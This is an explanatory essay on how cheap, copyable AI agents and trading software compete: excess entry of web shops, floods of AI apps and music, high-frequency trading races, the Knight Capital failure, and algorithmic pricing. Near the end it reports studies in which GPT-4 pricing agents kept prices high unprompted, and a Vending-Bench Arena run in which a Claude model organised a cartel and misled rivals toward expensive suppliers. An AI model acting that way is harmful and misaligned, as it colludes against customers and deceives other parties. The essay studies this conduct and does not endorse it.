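The calculation assumes that all shops are equally good. If an hour of human help brought in five times as many customers, supervised shops could stay open as long as autonomous ones. It also assumes that customers have no loyalty. A supervised shop whose regulars spend $50 a day can stay open however many newcomers enter the market.

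Finally, it assumes that total spending stays at $60,000. New shops might attract new spending, but demand can also shrink if customers use agents to do without sellers. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey of organisations in which 32% of respondents had skipped at least one software purchase because they could build the software with coding agents. The survey doesn't show how much revenue sellers lost, and purchased software's share of US investment has kept growing. Lost demand of this kind is less of a risk for phone cases, since few customers can make their own.

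### How many copies each owner runs

A single owner would run as few shops as possible, because each new one would only take customers from the others. An owner with rivals takes customers mostly from them. Suppose there are m owners, and each picks the number of shops that earns the most given what the others are doing. The total number of shops is then

N = (R / c) × (1 − 1/m),

where R is total spending in the market, here $60,000 a day, and c is the running cost of $10.

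| Owners | Shops per owner | All shops | Total running cost per day | Profit per owner per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | $10 | $59,990 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 3,000 | $30,000 | $15,000 |
| 5 | 960 | 4,800 | $48,000 | $2,400 |
| 10 | 540 | 5,400 | $54,000 | $600 |

The formula gives zero shops for a single owner, so the table uses one instead, with the generous assumption that this shop could serve every customer for $10 a day.

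Two owners with one shop each would each make $29,990 a day. But if one opens a second shop, that owner gets two-thirds of the customers, so both keep adding shops until each has 1,500 and makes half as much as before. This is an arms race in the number of copies, and customers gain nothing from the extra 2,998 shops. The owners could avoid this by agreeing to limit their shops, which would be a form of collusion.

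Cheaper copies don't make the owners as a group any richer in this model. If both owners had supervised shops at $50 a day, each would run 300 and still make $15,000 a day. When the running cost falls for everyone, the owners spend the whole saving on more copies. The higher profits that Omohundro expected from cheap copying go only to an owner whose rivals cannot copy as cheaply. If only one of the two had autonomous shops, that owner would make about $41,700 a day and the other about $1,700.

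### More shops than buyers need

Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, explain why free entry can bring in more sellers than is useful. They compare the number of firms that enter a market with the number that would be best for buyers and sellers together, taking as given how firms behave once they are in. In their basic model the firms sell identical products, and each pays a set-up cost to enter. If existing firms sell less whenever a new one arrives, the newcomer is "stealing" business. It counts those sales as a gain, although customers were already buying the product from somebody else. The total benefit from one more firm is

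the new firm's profit − (price − marginal cost) × (sales the other firms lose).

Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit, such as one more phone case. Under free entry, the last firm to enter makes zero profit, so if price is above marginal cost, it does more harm than good.

In an example where demand falls in a straight line as price rises and each firm chooses how much to sell, seven firms enter when three would be best, and 26 enter when eight would be best. This excess entry wastes only 7.8% of the greatest possible benefit in the first case and 3.8% in the second.

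Mankiw and Whinston prove that the loss from excess entry shrinks to nothing as set-up costs fall, provided that competition pushes prices down to marginal cost. If prices stay high, lower set-up costs reduce the waste per firm but let more firms in. In one of their examples, the firms act as a cartel and newcomers keep entering until set-up costs have used up all the profit, which wastes half of the possible benefit. The web shops resemble the cartel because total spending in the web-shop example is fixed. At 6,000 copies, running costs use up the entire $60,000.

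Customers do better if the extra shops compete on price. Suppose competition halves the shops' margins and customers buy the same goods as before. Customers then save $30,000 a day, and only 3,000 autonomous shops can survive on what is left, instead of 6,000.

New shops can also add value by selling something new. A shop with cases for an obscure phone benefits its customers by more than it earns from them, so its owner has too little reason to open it. Mankiw and Whinston show that this effect can outweigh business stealing, in which case too few firms enter. *Free entry versus socially optimal entry* (2014) proves that too few also enter when a newcomer raises its rivals' sales, as an early shop might by making a new product better known. Identical copies probably add the least variety, because a thousand agents with the same instructions tend to pick the same products.

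One way to tell business stealing from useful entry is to check whether total sales grow as sellers enter. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting* did this by estimating how listening and revenue changed with the number of stations in 135 US metropolitan areas. AI coding tools have since made a rough version of this test possible in app stores.

### Apps and books

The number of new apps in Apple's App Store each year fell by 48% between 2016 and 2024, according to *The Vibe Coding Effect?* (Tilley, 2026). It then grew by 30% in 2025, to nearly 600,000, as AI tools made apps much easier to write. *Apple's App Store is on pace to add 1 million new apps* (TechSpot, 2026) reports almost 560,000 more in the first half of 2026. That was about double the number a year earlier, while downloads rose by just 2%, according to *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026* (Mendes,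 2026). If new apps kept the same share of all downloads, the average new app got about half as many as a year earlier.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines new apps on the App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and the software site SourceForge. The number of new apps rose sharply on the App Store and the Chrome Web Store, less on Google Play, and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise on any of the four, and a growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them; the data don't show which.

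Both explanations suggest that it would be hard to earn money from one more app. But these figures measure attention rather than income, and the surge has a precedent, since developers added 890,000 apps in 2016 without such tools. The new apps also aren't copies of an autonomous business. TechSpot attributes most of the surge to people with little or no coding experience, who still decide what to make and submit it themselves.

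Demirer and colleagues estimate that using all three generations of AI coding tools raised the number of code changes developers made by 180%, but the number of finished releases by only 30%. People still had to review the code and launch the product, which seems to have limited how many new apps came out. If agents took over those steps too, many more apps could reach the stores, though the figures give no evidence that more people would use them.

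Demirer and colleagues also cite studies of other markets. Reimers and Waldfogel found that language models tripled the number of new books released on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while average quality fell. Goldberg and Lam found that a large increase in supply on a stock image marketplace crowded out existing sellers, which is closer to business stealing than the result for books.

### Music and automated filters

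The French music streaming service Deezer publishes some of the most detailed figures on a flooded market. Belfiore (2026) reports in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés* that fully AI-generated tracks rose from 10,000 a day in January 2025 to 90,000 a day in June 2026. By then they made up more than half of all new tracks on peak days, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Over half of all new uploads to Deezer are AI*.

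Few people listen to AI tracks, which account for 1% to 3% of streams. Deezer says that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. The rate across the whole catalogue was 8%, according to CelebrityAccess' *Deezer Makes Its AI Detection Tech Available To The Music Industry* (2026). At the 85% rate, genuine plays of AI music make up 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

In a typical streaming fraud, someone uploads tracks and has bots play them to collect royalties. Streaming services generally pay musicians from a shared pool, so fake plays take money from the other musicians, much as an extra web shop takes a share of the $60,000. The fraudster also avoids the self-funded agents' problem of finding customers, because the bots act as customers and can be copied like any other software.

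Deezer responded with its own automation, a detection tool that it has run since the start of 2025. The tool tagged more than 13.4 million AI tracks that year. Deezer keeps tagged tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, and it pays no royalties on streams it identifies as fraudulent. In July 2026 it announced that it would also delete AI tracks used for fraud and those that nobody had streamed for six months. Other services have followed, including TIDAL, which announced in June that it would block royalties for all fully AI-generated music.

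Deezer licenses its detector to other companies, so it has an interest in making the problem look serious. Its filter also helps explain why AI tracks get so few plays, since listeners rarely come across music that Deezer doesn't recommend. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October, nearly 57% had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. One track is a low threshold, but the figure suggests that AI music finds more listeners on services that do less to hide it.

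Filters make copying more expensive. If a marketplace blocks nine out of ten new web shops after their owner has paid to start them, each shop that gets through costs ten times as much, just as it would if nine out of ten business ideas failed. Copies are also easier to filter than unrelated sellers because they share an underlying model. For example, Deezer's tool can recognise music from popular generators such as Suno and Udio, so it can catch tracks from many uploaders.

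Human review is harder to scale up. Apple reviews apps before it lists them, and developers have complained that approval now takes much longer. Apple denies this and says it approves 90% of apps within 48 hours.

A marketplace could instead charge for entry, much like the entry tax that Mankiw and Whinston suggest for markets with too many firms. A fee of $5 per shop per day would cut the largest possible number of autonomous web shops from 6,000 to 4,000, but would cut the number of supervised ones only from 1,200 to about 1,090. The marketplace would collect up to $20,000 a day that owners would otherwise have spent on computing. A flat fee narrows the advantage of autonomous copies without anyone needing to identify them, though it would also keep out some small shops that buyers would have liked.

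### One agent for everyone

Customers won't look at all 6,000 shops and are likely to choose one with good reviews or one that the marketplace lists near the top. A popular human tradesman eventually runs out of time and turns customers away, which leaves work for others. A well-regarded agent can serve every customer if its owner pays for the computing. Cheap copying could therefore produce a market with one large seller instead of thousands of small ones.

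*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* tests this in a simulated freelance marketplace. In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or trains to improve one of its skills. Each agent has a public reputation for each type of job, based on its past performance, but its true skill is hidden. The marketplace ranks bids by price and reputation and limits how many jobs one agent can take per round.

Researchers simulated 100 agents acting at random and repeated the simulation 20 times. Agents with the best reputations got more of the work when the capacity limit was higher. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality, is 0 if all agents get equal amounts and close to 1 if one gets nearly everything. It was 0.70 when all jobs needed the same skill, but only 0.24 with 64 types of job, because agents could then build separate reputations. This suggests that a market for one standard product is more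 likely to end up with a dominant agent than a market with many specialities.

The researchers then had eight language models compete alongside two simple fixed strategies for 100 rounds. The two most successful models, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5, each got about 15% of the market, compared with less than 4% for the weakest, Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-OSS-120B got its share by bidding low, and its winning bids averaged 55% of the client's budget. This experiment could not have produced a monopoly, because an agent could take at most three of the 16 jobs posted in each round. The simulation also leaves out computing costs and disputes over finished work, so it is better at showing how reputation concentrates a market than at predicting how concentrated the market would become.

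A head start makes the effect stronger. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) simulates ten users who put factual questions to competing AI systems and gradually come to favour those that answered correctly. The most accurate system, Qwen3, would have received 28.9% of the questions if users had divided them in proportion to benchmark scores. It ended up with 57.8% when it was there from the start and 36% when it arrived halfway through. Even a late arrival could do well if it was clearly better, but being there from the start added another 22 percentage points. The simulation had only ten users, so the exact shares don't mean much.

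Hadfield and Koh suggest that markets may also become concentrated because a firm's marginal costs may fall as it grows. Its agents produce data as they work, and the firm can use that data to improve every copy. Human firms also learn from experience, but slow communication and the need to supervise employees with interests of their own limit their size. Hadfield and Koh think agents might largely escape both limits.

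The web shops have no such advantage, because every copy costs the same $10 a day to run. But suppose one owner learned enough from running a large number of shops to cut the cost to $8. This owner could hold revenue per shop just under $10 by running slightly more than 6,000 shops. Every rival would then lose money, while the owner made nearly $2 per shop, or about $12,000 a day. An owner with a small cost advantage can take a whole market when the products are identical and customers don't care who sells them.

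Agents may also help large firms expand into new industries. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which firms can merge to combine their skills or split to separate them. As it becomes cheaper to keep different skills in one firm, and as different markets come to need similar skills, the economy can switch suddenly from many specialists to a few firms that operate in almost every market.

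Customers may find it hard to leave a dominant agent. Personal agents such as Meta's Muse learn their users' preferences and use their email, calendars and bank accounts. In *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, von Thun argues that this makes the agents much harder to replace than a chatbot, and that large technology companies gain a further advantage by bundling agents with products people already use. He directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, but he accepts that the market for agents is still competitive.

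Hadfield and Koh caution that a large firm doesn't necessarily have market power, and that market power doesn't necessarily harm consumers. If anyone can open a rival web shop for $500, even an owner with every customer has to be careful about raising prices. That protection is weaker if newcomers start without reviews and have to get past a filter. Filters and reputation protect buyers from a flood of bad copies, but they make it harder for good newcomers to challenge the leader. If one owner took the whole market, the race to add copies would stop, because the owner's new shops would only take customers from its existing ones.

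## Races to act faster

Trading firms have to reach the best offers before their rivals. In high-frequency trading, computers post, cancel and accept offers within tiny fractions of a second. High-frequency trading was Omohundro's leading commercial example, and economists have measured it better than any other automated business arms race.

The race starts when news on one exchange makes an offer on another out of date. Suppose a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, trades in New York, while futures on the index trade in Chicago. These futures are contracts to buy or sell the index later at a price fixed now.

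1. A market maker, a firm that earns its living by offering both to buy and to sell, has offered to sell 1,000 shares of the fund in New York at $100.01 each.
2. The futures price jumps in Chicago, so a share of the fund is now worth $100.11.
3. For a moment the old offer is still open. Other firms send orders to buy at $100.01, and the market maker sends a message to cancel.
4. The New York exchange processes these messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. If a buy order comes first, its sender makes 10 cents a share, or $100, at the market maker's expense, and the other orders fail. If the cancellation comes first, nobody makes anything.

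Traders call this sniping, and economists call it latency arbitrage. All the firms see the same public price, so the winner needs no special knowledge. A firm that reacts in 50 microseconds (millionths of a second) gets the $100 if its fastest rival takes 51, and nothing if a rival takes 49. If every firm became twice as fast, the same firm would win the same $100.

Market makers also need speed, so they can cancel outdated offers before other firms trade on them. According to Finance News Network's *High-Frequency Traders Chase Speed of Light*, Donald MacKenzie, who has written a history of electronic trading, told Bloomberg that this contest is what makes the business an arms race.

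Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, measured how long price gaps between Chicago and New York lasted. According to a summary of their results by the economist Cochrane (2014), a gap could last 100 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) in 2005, but by 2011 few lasted more than 10. The profit from each gap hardly changed. A person needs about 200 milliseconds to react, so people were already too slow to exploit these gaps in 2005.

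More competition raised the speed a firm needed to win but didn't reduce the winner's gain, because the size of a price gap depends on how far the price has jumped in Chicago, however many firms are watching. Web shops, by contrast, each take in less when more of them open.

Budish and colleagues valued this one trade at about $75 million a year. *Low Latency Trading on Macroeconomic Announcements* (2021) reports that Spread Networks built a $300 million cable between Chicago and New York, which cut three milliseconds from the round trip. The cable cost as much as four years' profit from the trade, and its advantage lasts only until a rival finds a faster route. The cable could also carry other trades, so its builders didn't have to recover its cost from this one alone.

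### Why both firms buy speed

Suppose two firms compete for opportunities worth $10 million a year. If they are equally fast, each wins half, and if one is faster, it wins everything. Faster equipment costs $3 million a year. Each firm's yearly profit depends on whether it and its rival buy the equipment.

| | Rival doesn't buy speed | Rival buys speed |
|---|---|---|
| Firm doesn't buy speed | $5 million | $0 |
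| Firm buys speed | $7 million | $2 million |

Buying speed earns the firm $2 million more than not buying it, whatever its rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both buy, and each makes $2 million instead of the $5 million it would have made if neither had bought it. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma.

If the opportunities are worth V and the equipment costs k, buying it adds

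V/2 − k

to a firm's profit in either column, so both firms buy whenever k is less than V/2. When somebody invents even faster equipment at the same price, they face the same table again. They end up with ever better machines and still make $2 million each.

The waste grows as more firms compete. With N equally fast firms, each makes a profit of V/N − k, so firms can keep entering until their total spending on speed, Nk, uses up the prize. In this example there is room for only three firms, because a fourth would make all of them lose money. The three spend a total of $9 million to win $10 million.

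In practice, a few firms stay ahead and do very well. Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko (2014), in *Risk and Return in High Frequency Trading*, studied two years of trading in S&P 500 futures. They found that the best firms earned a disproportionate share of revenue year after year, partly because they were faster. Investors bear much of the cost. A market maker who expects to lose $100 now and then to a sniper widens the spread, the gap between the prices at which it buys and sells, so everyone who trades with it pays a little more.

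### Counting the races

Ordinary market data show each race's winner but not its losers, because an order that arrives too late changes nothing on the exchange. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, solved this problem by obtaining all of the about 2.2 billion messages that firms sent to the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015, including the failed ones. They counted a race when at least two participants went after the same offer at almost the same moment, and some succeeded and others failed.

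The researchers found 537 races a day, or about one a minute, for an average stock in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest companies. The winner typically beat the runner-up by five to ten microseconds. These races accounted for 22% of all trading in FTSE 100 stocks, although the average race was worth only about £2. In about 4% of races, the winning message had arrived second but was processed first because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers.

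Six firms won 82% of the races and did most of the sniping. Other firms had posted 58% of the offers taken. The money therefore flowed mostly from slower firms to faster ones.

Aquilina and colleagues estimate that firms could win a total of about £60 million a year in the UK, and $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide, by being first. The worldwide estimate ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. It is extrapolated from nine weeks of trading in one country, so it is much less certain than the count of races. It also leaves out futures, bonds, currencies and options. Firms may spend more or less on speed than they could win by being first.

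The races add about half a basis point to the cost of trading, or 50 cents on a $10,000 trade. That is tiny for most people, but it adds up for a pension fund that trades billions of dollars. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that removing the races would cut the market's cost of liquidity, roughly what investors pay to trade immediately, by 17%.

### From microseconds to nanoseconds

The race has gone on since 2015. On the most active products at Deutsche Börse, the German exchange company, about ten firms react within 43 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) of the fastest time its system allows, according to the company's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025). Light travels about 13 meters in that time. To keep the contest fair, the company makes sure no firm's cable is more than 35 centimeters longer than another's.

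Some firms save time by starting to send an order when the first bit of new market data arrives, then reading the rest while the order is on its way. If the data turn out to be uninteresting, they can change the order's address partway through sending it, so that the exchange discards it. Deutsche Börse introduced the discard address in 2020 because useless orders were putting a heavy load on its system. The number of messages reaching the system fell significantly, but the number of discarded messages has risen steadily since.

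Mosaic Finance, a French trading firm, says that rivals on Eurex, Deutsche Börse's futures exchange, sent streams of malformed data so that part of each order was already in place when news arrived. Mosaic's laboratory tests suggested that this gained up to 6.4 nanoseconds and made a firm four times as likely to be first, according to Global Trading's *Eurex’s frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say*. Eurex says the technique it knows of is allowed and that the packets never reached the trading system. A court rejected Mosaic's case on procedural grounds without deciding who was right, but Eurex still announced stricter limits on such traffic from 20 April 2026. Whoever is right, the dispute shows how much trading firms value a few nanoseconds.

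Other exchanges are harder to study. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) examined data from CME, the Chicago futures exchange, and found trades only microseconds apart. Races are the leading explanation, but the study couldn't confirm this because CME's public data leave out failed orders.

Cryptocurrency trading has also become faster, but with a different effect on profits. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) studied traders who exploit price differences through sequences of linked trades. On the exchange Binance, the delay between the first and second trades fell from 70 to 80 milliseconds to under 10 for most sequences of one common type. The profit per sequence fell over time, whereas the profit per price gap between Chicago and New York had held steady. Competition can therefore reduce profits as well as delays. It may have done so in crypto because the price differences were larger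 to begin with.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

People can't approve each decision made by software that acts thousands of times faster than they do, and they may not be able to stop a bad one in time. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, tried to fill 212 customer orders but didn't register when they had been filled. It sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes, according to the account by the SEC, the US stock market regulator, in CLMR's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*. The SEC found that Knight traded 397 million shares, built up several billion dollars of unwanted positions, and lost more than $460 million.

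Knight had staff on hand, and its system sent them 97 emails pointing to the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains that the emails weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Once trading began, technicians looked for the fault while the orders kept going out. According to Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, Knight hadn't connected its risk-monitoring program to the software that sent orders, so the orders didn't stop automatically when losses passed the firm's limits.

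Another supervisor might have noticed the emails, but if the losses had built up evenly, the firm would still have lost about $51 million before a person stopped the orders after five minutes. An automatic limit could have stopped them within seconds. At this speed, people can help mostly by deciding beforehand when the software must stop.

Competition can discourage trading firms from installing such limits voluntarily, even though Knight bore most of the loss from its own fault. Every check delays an order, and in a race that firms win by nanoseconds, a firm that checks more carefully than its rivals may never be first. A rule that requires every firm to make the same check removes that disadvantage. The SEC already had a rule requiring firms to control these risks, and Knight paid $12 million to settle charges that it had broken that rule, less than 3% of what the fault had cost. Investors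 rescued the firm, which later merged with a rival, Getco, according to Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown*.

### What investors got from automation

Computers also made trading much cheaper. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* cites early evidence that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made quoted prices more informative. *Low Latency Trading on Macroeconomic Announcements* lists several studies that found fast trading made it easier to buy and sell and reduced short-term price swings. Even with the races, an investor would probably prefer today's market to the trading floors of the 1980s.

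That is a good defense of automation but a weaker defense of the race. Aquilina and colleagues point out that most of the fall in trading costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, when computers were replacing people. In the later race, firms that already used computers competed to make them slightly faster.

Newer data also suggest that the final gains in speed do little to improve prices. *Nanosecond Microstructure* (Taibi, Osterrieder and Schlamp) sorted trading in European stock index futures from January to August 2025 by reaction time, and checked whether the price moved in the direction each reaction implied over the next 15 seconds. Firms that typically reacted in 4.4 to 4.8 microseconds did best on this test. The fastest firms, at 0.11 to 0.12 microseconds, did no better than ordinary traders, although they were about six times as active as the firms that did best. The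 study covers only one contract. One of its authors works for Deutsche Börse, which sells fast connections and so has little reason to play down the value of speed.

The fastest trading firms use specialized chips that can follow only simple rules, such as buying when a price passes a certain level. Nobody approves the chips' trades, but the chips are far simpler than software that pursues a goal over many steps. A language model that takes even one second to answer would be millions of times too slow to compete. Competition on speed therefore led firms to take people out of these decisions, and then led the fastest firms to give up most of the intelligence in their automated systems too.

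### Taking away the prize

Budish and colleagues blame the race on exchanges that handle messages one at a time, because one firm then has to come first even if ten react at the same moment. They propose *frequent batch auctions*, in which the exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then carries out all the trades at a single price.

In the example, the market maker would normally have time to cancel the offer at $100.01 before the auction. If it didn't cancel, the firms that wanted the shares would bid against each other until the price was close to $100.11, leaving almost no profit. Being a microsecond faster would help only if the news arrived in the last microsecond or so before an auction, about one time in 100,000.

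Exchanges can also use a *speed bump*, a short delay for incoming orders. *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (2020) describes an asymmetric speed bump, which delays only the orders that might snipe and so gives the market maker a tiny head start. A third proposal is to auction the first place in the queue, so that the winner would pay the trading venue instead of spending the money on cables and chips. *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (2025) studies this on blockchains.

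The case for batch auctions still rests mainly on theory. In the model in *Speed and Learning in High-Frequency Auctions* (2020), auctions reduce what fast traders earn from outdated offers, but very frequent auctions make it more likely that only one fast trader takes part in each. That trader has nobody to bid against and keeps the profit. Longer intervals between auctions work better but also make ordinary investors wait longer.

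Exchanges have shown more interest in speed bumps. IEX, a US stock exchange, introduced a 350-microsecond delay to reduce sniping, according to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024). Aquilina and colleagues list later proposals from several other exchanges, including the Chicago Stock Exchange and the London Metal Exchange. They add that regulators had to rule on some of these, but that by 2021 there was still no broad agreement on what rules, if any, were appropriate.

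A delay that applies equally to every message would not help, because it leaves the order of arrival unchanged and the same firm still wins. A single exchange is also a poor place to test a delay, because the same US stocks trade on more than a dozen other exchanges, and traders who dislike the delay can trade on those instead.

*How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) cites work by Budish and others arguing that established exchanges don't adopt batch auctions because they make money by selling speed, such as space for a firm's computers next to their own. Both firms in the two-firm table would gain from a rule against buying speed, but the exchange, which is best placed to impose that rule, makes money from those purchases.

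### Where else being first pays

Speed races need a prize that goes entirely to one firm, and rivals who all learn about it at the same moment. Few businesses give everything to whoever is first. In the two-firm example, suppose the faster firm wins only 5% of the $10 million and the two split the rest evenly, however fast they are. Buying speed would then earn a firm at most an extra $250,000 a year, and neither firm would pay $3 million for it.

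The web shop rarely meets those conditions. A customer who asks whether a phone case fits is happy to wait ten seconds for an answer and wouldn't notice if it came in five. The shop's agent might race others for the last of a supplier's discounted stock, as people already do for concert tickets, but such opportunities bring in only a small part of the shop's income. Online retailers do compete to change their prices quickly, but a slow one usually loses only some of its sales.

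Trading also offers little evidence that cheap copies drive the race. If a firm ran a thousand copies of its program on the same stock, only one could take each old offer. Aquilina and colleagues looked for firms sending the same message through several accounts to exploit the exchange's random delays, and found no sign of it. Copying does help a firm use its fast connection for hundreds of different stocks, which may be one reason why so few firms win most of the races. But the connection is the expensive part, and a rival can't copy it as cheaply as software.

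## Races to set prices and strike bargains

Online shops that compete to change their prices quickly use *repricing programs*, which do this automatically. A typical program runs at set intervals and does the same three things each time:

1. It collects rivals' current prices for the same product.
2. It applies a rule that the owner has chosen, such as "charge one cent less than the cheapest rival, but never less than $12".
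3. It posts the new price, which stands until the next run.

Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms* explains that retailers often run pricing programs once a day or once an hour, and that the programs can also take account of recent sales and stock.

Suppose the web shop and one rival sell the same phone case on a marketplace for $15, and both pay their supplier $10. Each sells 12 a day and earns $60 after paying the supplier. If buyers always choose the cheaper offer, a rival that cuts its price to $14.99 gets all the orders until the shop responds. A shop that updates its prices once a day could lose $60 before it reacts, while one that updates every hour would lose at most $2.50. Faster updates also give the rival less reason to cut its price.

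If both shops use the one-cent rule without a lower limit, they go from $15 to the supplier's price in 500 cuts, which takes about ten days if each updates hourly, or four hours if each updates every minute. Rules can also push prices up. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two Amazon sellers who had automated the price of a textbook about flies. One charged 0.9983 times the other's price, and the other charged 1.270589 times the first's. Each round raised both prices by about 27%, and the book reached $23.7 million before anyone stepped in. Eisen guessed that the higher-priced seller didn't own a copy and planned to buy one from the other seller if an order came in.

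### Why unequal speed can raise prices

Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, show that faster price changes can weaken competition when one firm is faster than another, even without any agreement between the firms.

To see how, suppose that some buyers prefer one shop's photos or delivery times, so a slightly cheaper rival no longer takes every order. The markup is the price minus the $10 that the supplier charges, and each shop's orders per day are

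16 − 2.4 × (its own markup) + 1.6 × (its rival's markup).

If both shops set prices at the same moment, each does best with a markup of $5, and they take in $60 a day as before. Now suppose one shop changes its price once a week and the other every hour. The slow shop's owner knows the fast shop will respond to any price the slow shop posts. For each extra dollar the slow shop charges, the fast shop's best response is to charge about 33 cents more. The slow shop therefore loses fewer customers when it raises its price than it would if its rival's price stayed fixed, so the owner sets a higher price.

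| | Price, slow shop | Price, fast shop | Left per day after paying the supplier, slow shop | Left per day after paying the supplier, fast shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equally fast | $15.00 | $15.00 | $60.00 | $60.00 |
| One faster | $15.71 | $15.24 | $60.95 | $65.85 |

Both shops earn more, and their customers pay for it. The fast shop is the cheaper of the two and gains the most.

Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from five large online retailers. The retailers changed prices at regular intervals, from an hour to a week, and the faster ones appeared to follow rules based on rivals' prices. The retailers that updated weekly charged roughly 30% more for the same medicines than the fastest one, though some of that gap may exist because the fastest retailer also had lower costs. By fitting a model to the data, Brown and MacKay estimated that the pricing technology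 raised average prices by about 5%. In their theoretical model, prices also rise more after a merger when firms use pricing algorithms.

In the example, the slow shop has no reason to catch up. If it bought an hourly program, both shops would be back at $60 a day, and the slow shop would lose 95 cents a day plus the cost of the program. In high-frequency trading, by contrast, a slower firm may win nothing, so it has to keep buying speed. A race in pricing speed can stop with one firm ahead and the other content to follow, as long as buyers don't all choose the cheapest offer.

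The result is awkward for competition law, which mainly forbids agreements. In *Dynamic pricing algorithms consumer harm and regulatory response*, a 2022 law article, MacKay and a co-author treat it as a distinct kind of harm to consumers because it needs neither an agreement nor an understanding between the firms. In a letter to the UK's competition authority, MacKay and Brown called it a fundamental way in which algorithms can reduce competition.

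### How programs learn to keep prices high

The two shops could do much better by both charging $20, which would bring each $80 a day. But if one sticks to $20, the other can drop to $16.67 and take in $106.67, leaving the first with $26.67. The high price is therefore stable only if each shop expects that undercutting would hurt it later.

Suppose the punishment is a return to $15. The cheating shop gains an extra $26.67 a day until its rival reacts, and afterwards earns $20 a day less than it would have earned at the high price. Cheating doesn't pay if

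length of the price war > 1.33 × the rival's reaction time.

A rival that reacts in a week has to keep up the price war for more than nine days to make cheating unprofitable, while a rival that reacts in an hour has to keep it up for only 80 minutes. Fast programs therefore make price wars quicker but also easier to avoid.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple learning programs can find this out by trial and error. Their programs used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table with an estimate of how much each price will eventually earn in each situation. Here the situation was the prices that both firms had charged in the previous round. After each round, the program updates one entry:

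new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate for the next situation).

The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ sets how much weight future profit gets. With two firms, profits typically ended up about 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. For the web shops, that would be $77 a day. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own, and then both prices gradually rose again. The researchers had not given the programs a way to communicate or told them to cooperate.

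The pricing programs needed about 850,000 rounds to learn to charge high prices, which would take 97 years at one price change an hour. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but the program would then have to compete with rivals it hadn't trained with. Later researchers, including Abada and Lambin, argued that some of the high prices come from programs that stop experimenting too early rather than from a learned threat of punishment.

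In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a study of German petrol stations, Assad, Clark and colleagues found signs of the same thing in real markets. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017, but there was no public list of buyers, so the researchers looked for stations that suddenly began to change prices more often and respond to rivals faster. In places with two competing stations, profit margins didn't change when only one seemed to have adopted the software. When both seemed to have adopted it, margins rose by 28%, according to the 2020 version of the study. The increase began about a year after adoption, which is consistent with programs slowly learning not to undercut each other, though the researchers couldn't inspect the software.

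Language models don't need years of practice to set high prices. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), had agents based on GPT-4 set prices in a market much like Calvano's. The agents soon charged more than the competitive price, and their written plans mentioned the danger of starting a price war. Small changes in the wording of their instructions had a large effect on prices. Agents told to focus on long-run profit charged more than agents also told that a lower price brings more sales. An owner could therefore end up charging high prices without having asked the agent to do so.

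### Vending-Bench Arena

The agents in those experiments could only post prices. In Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version of Andon Labs' vending machine simulation, they can also email each other, trade goods and send money. Each agent runs its own machine at the same location for a simulated year, and customers almost always pick the cheapest option, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

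Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. The model also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and sold them chocolate bars at a large markup when those competitors ran short of stock.

In July 2026 Andon Labs put Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 in charge of machines on a busy tourist street in a simulated San Francisco. The agents knew their rivals were AIs but not which model ran which machine, because they went by human names. They could report unfair behavior to management, which never intervened.

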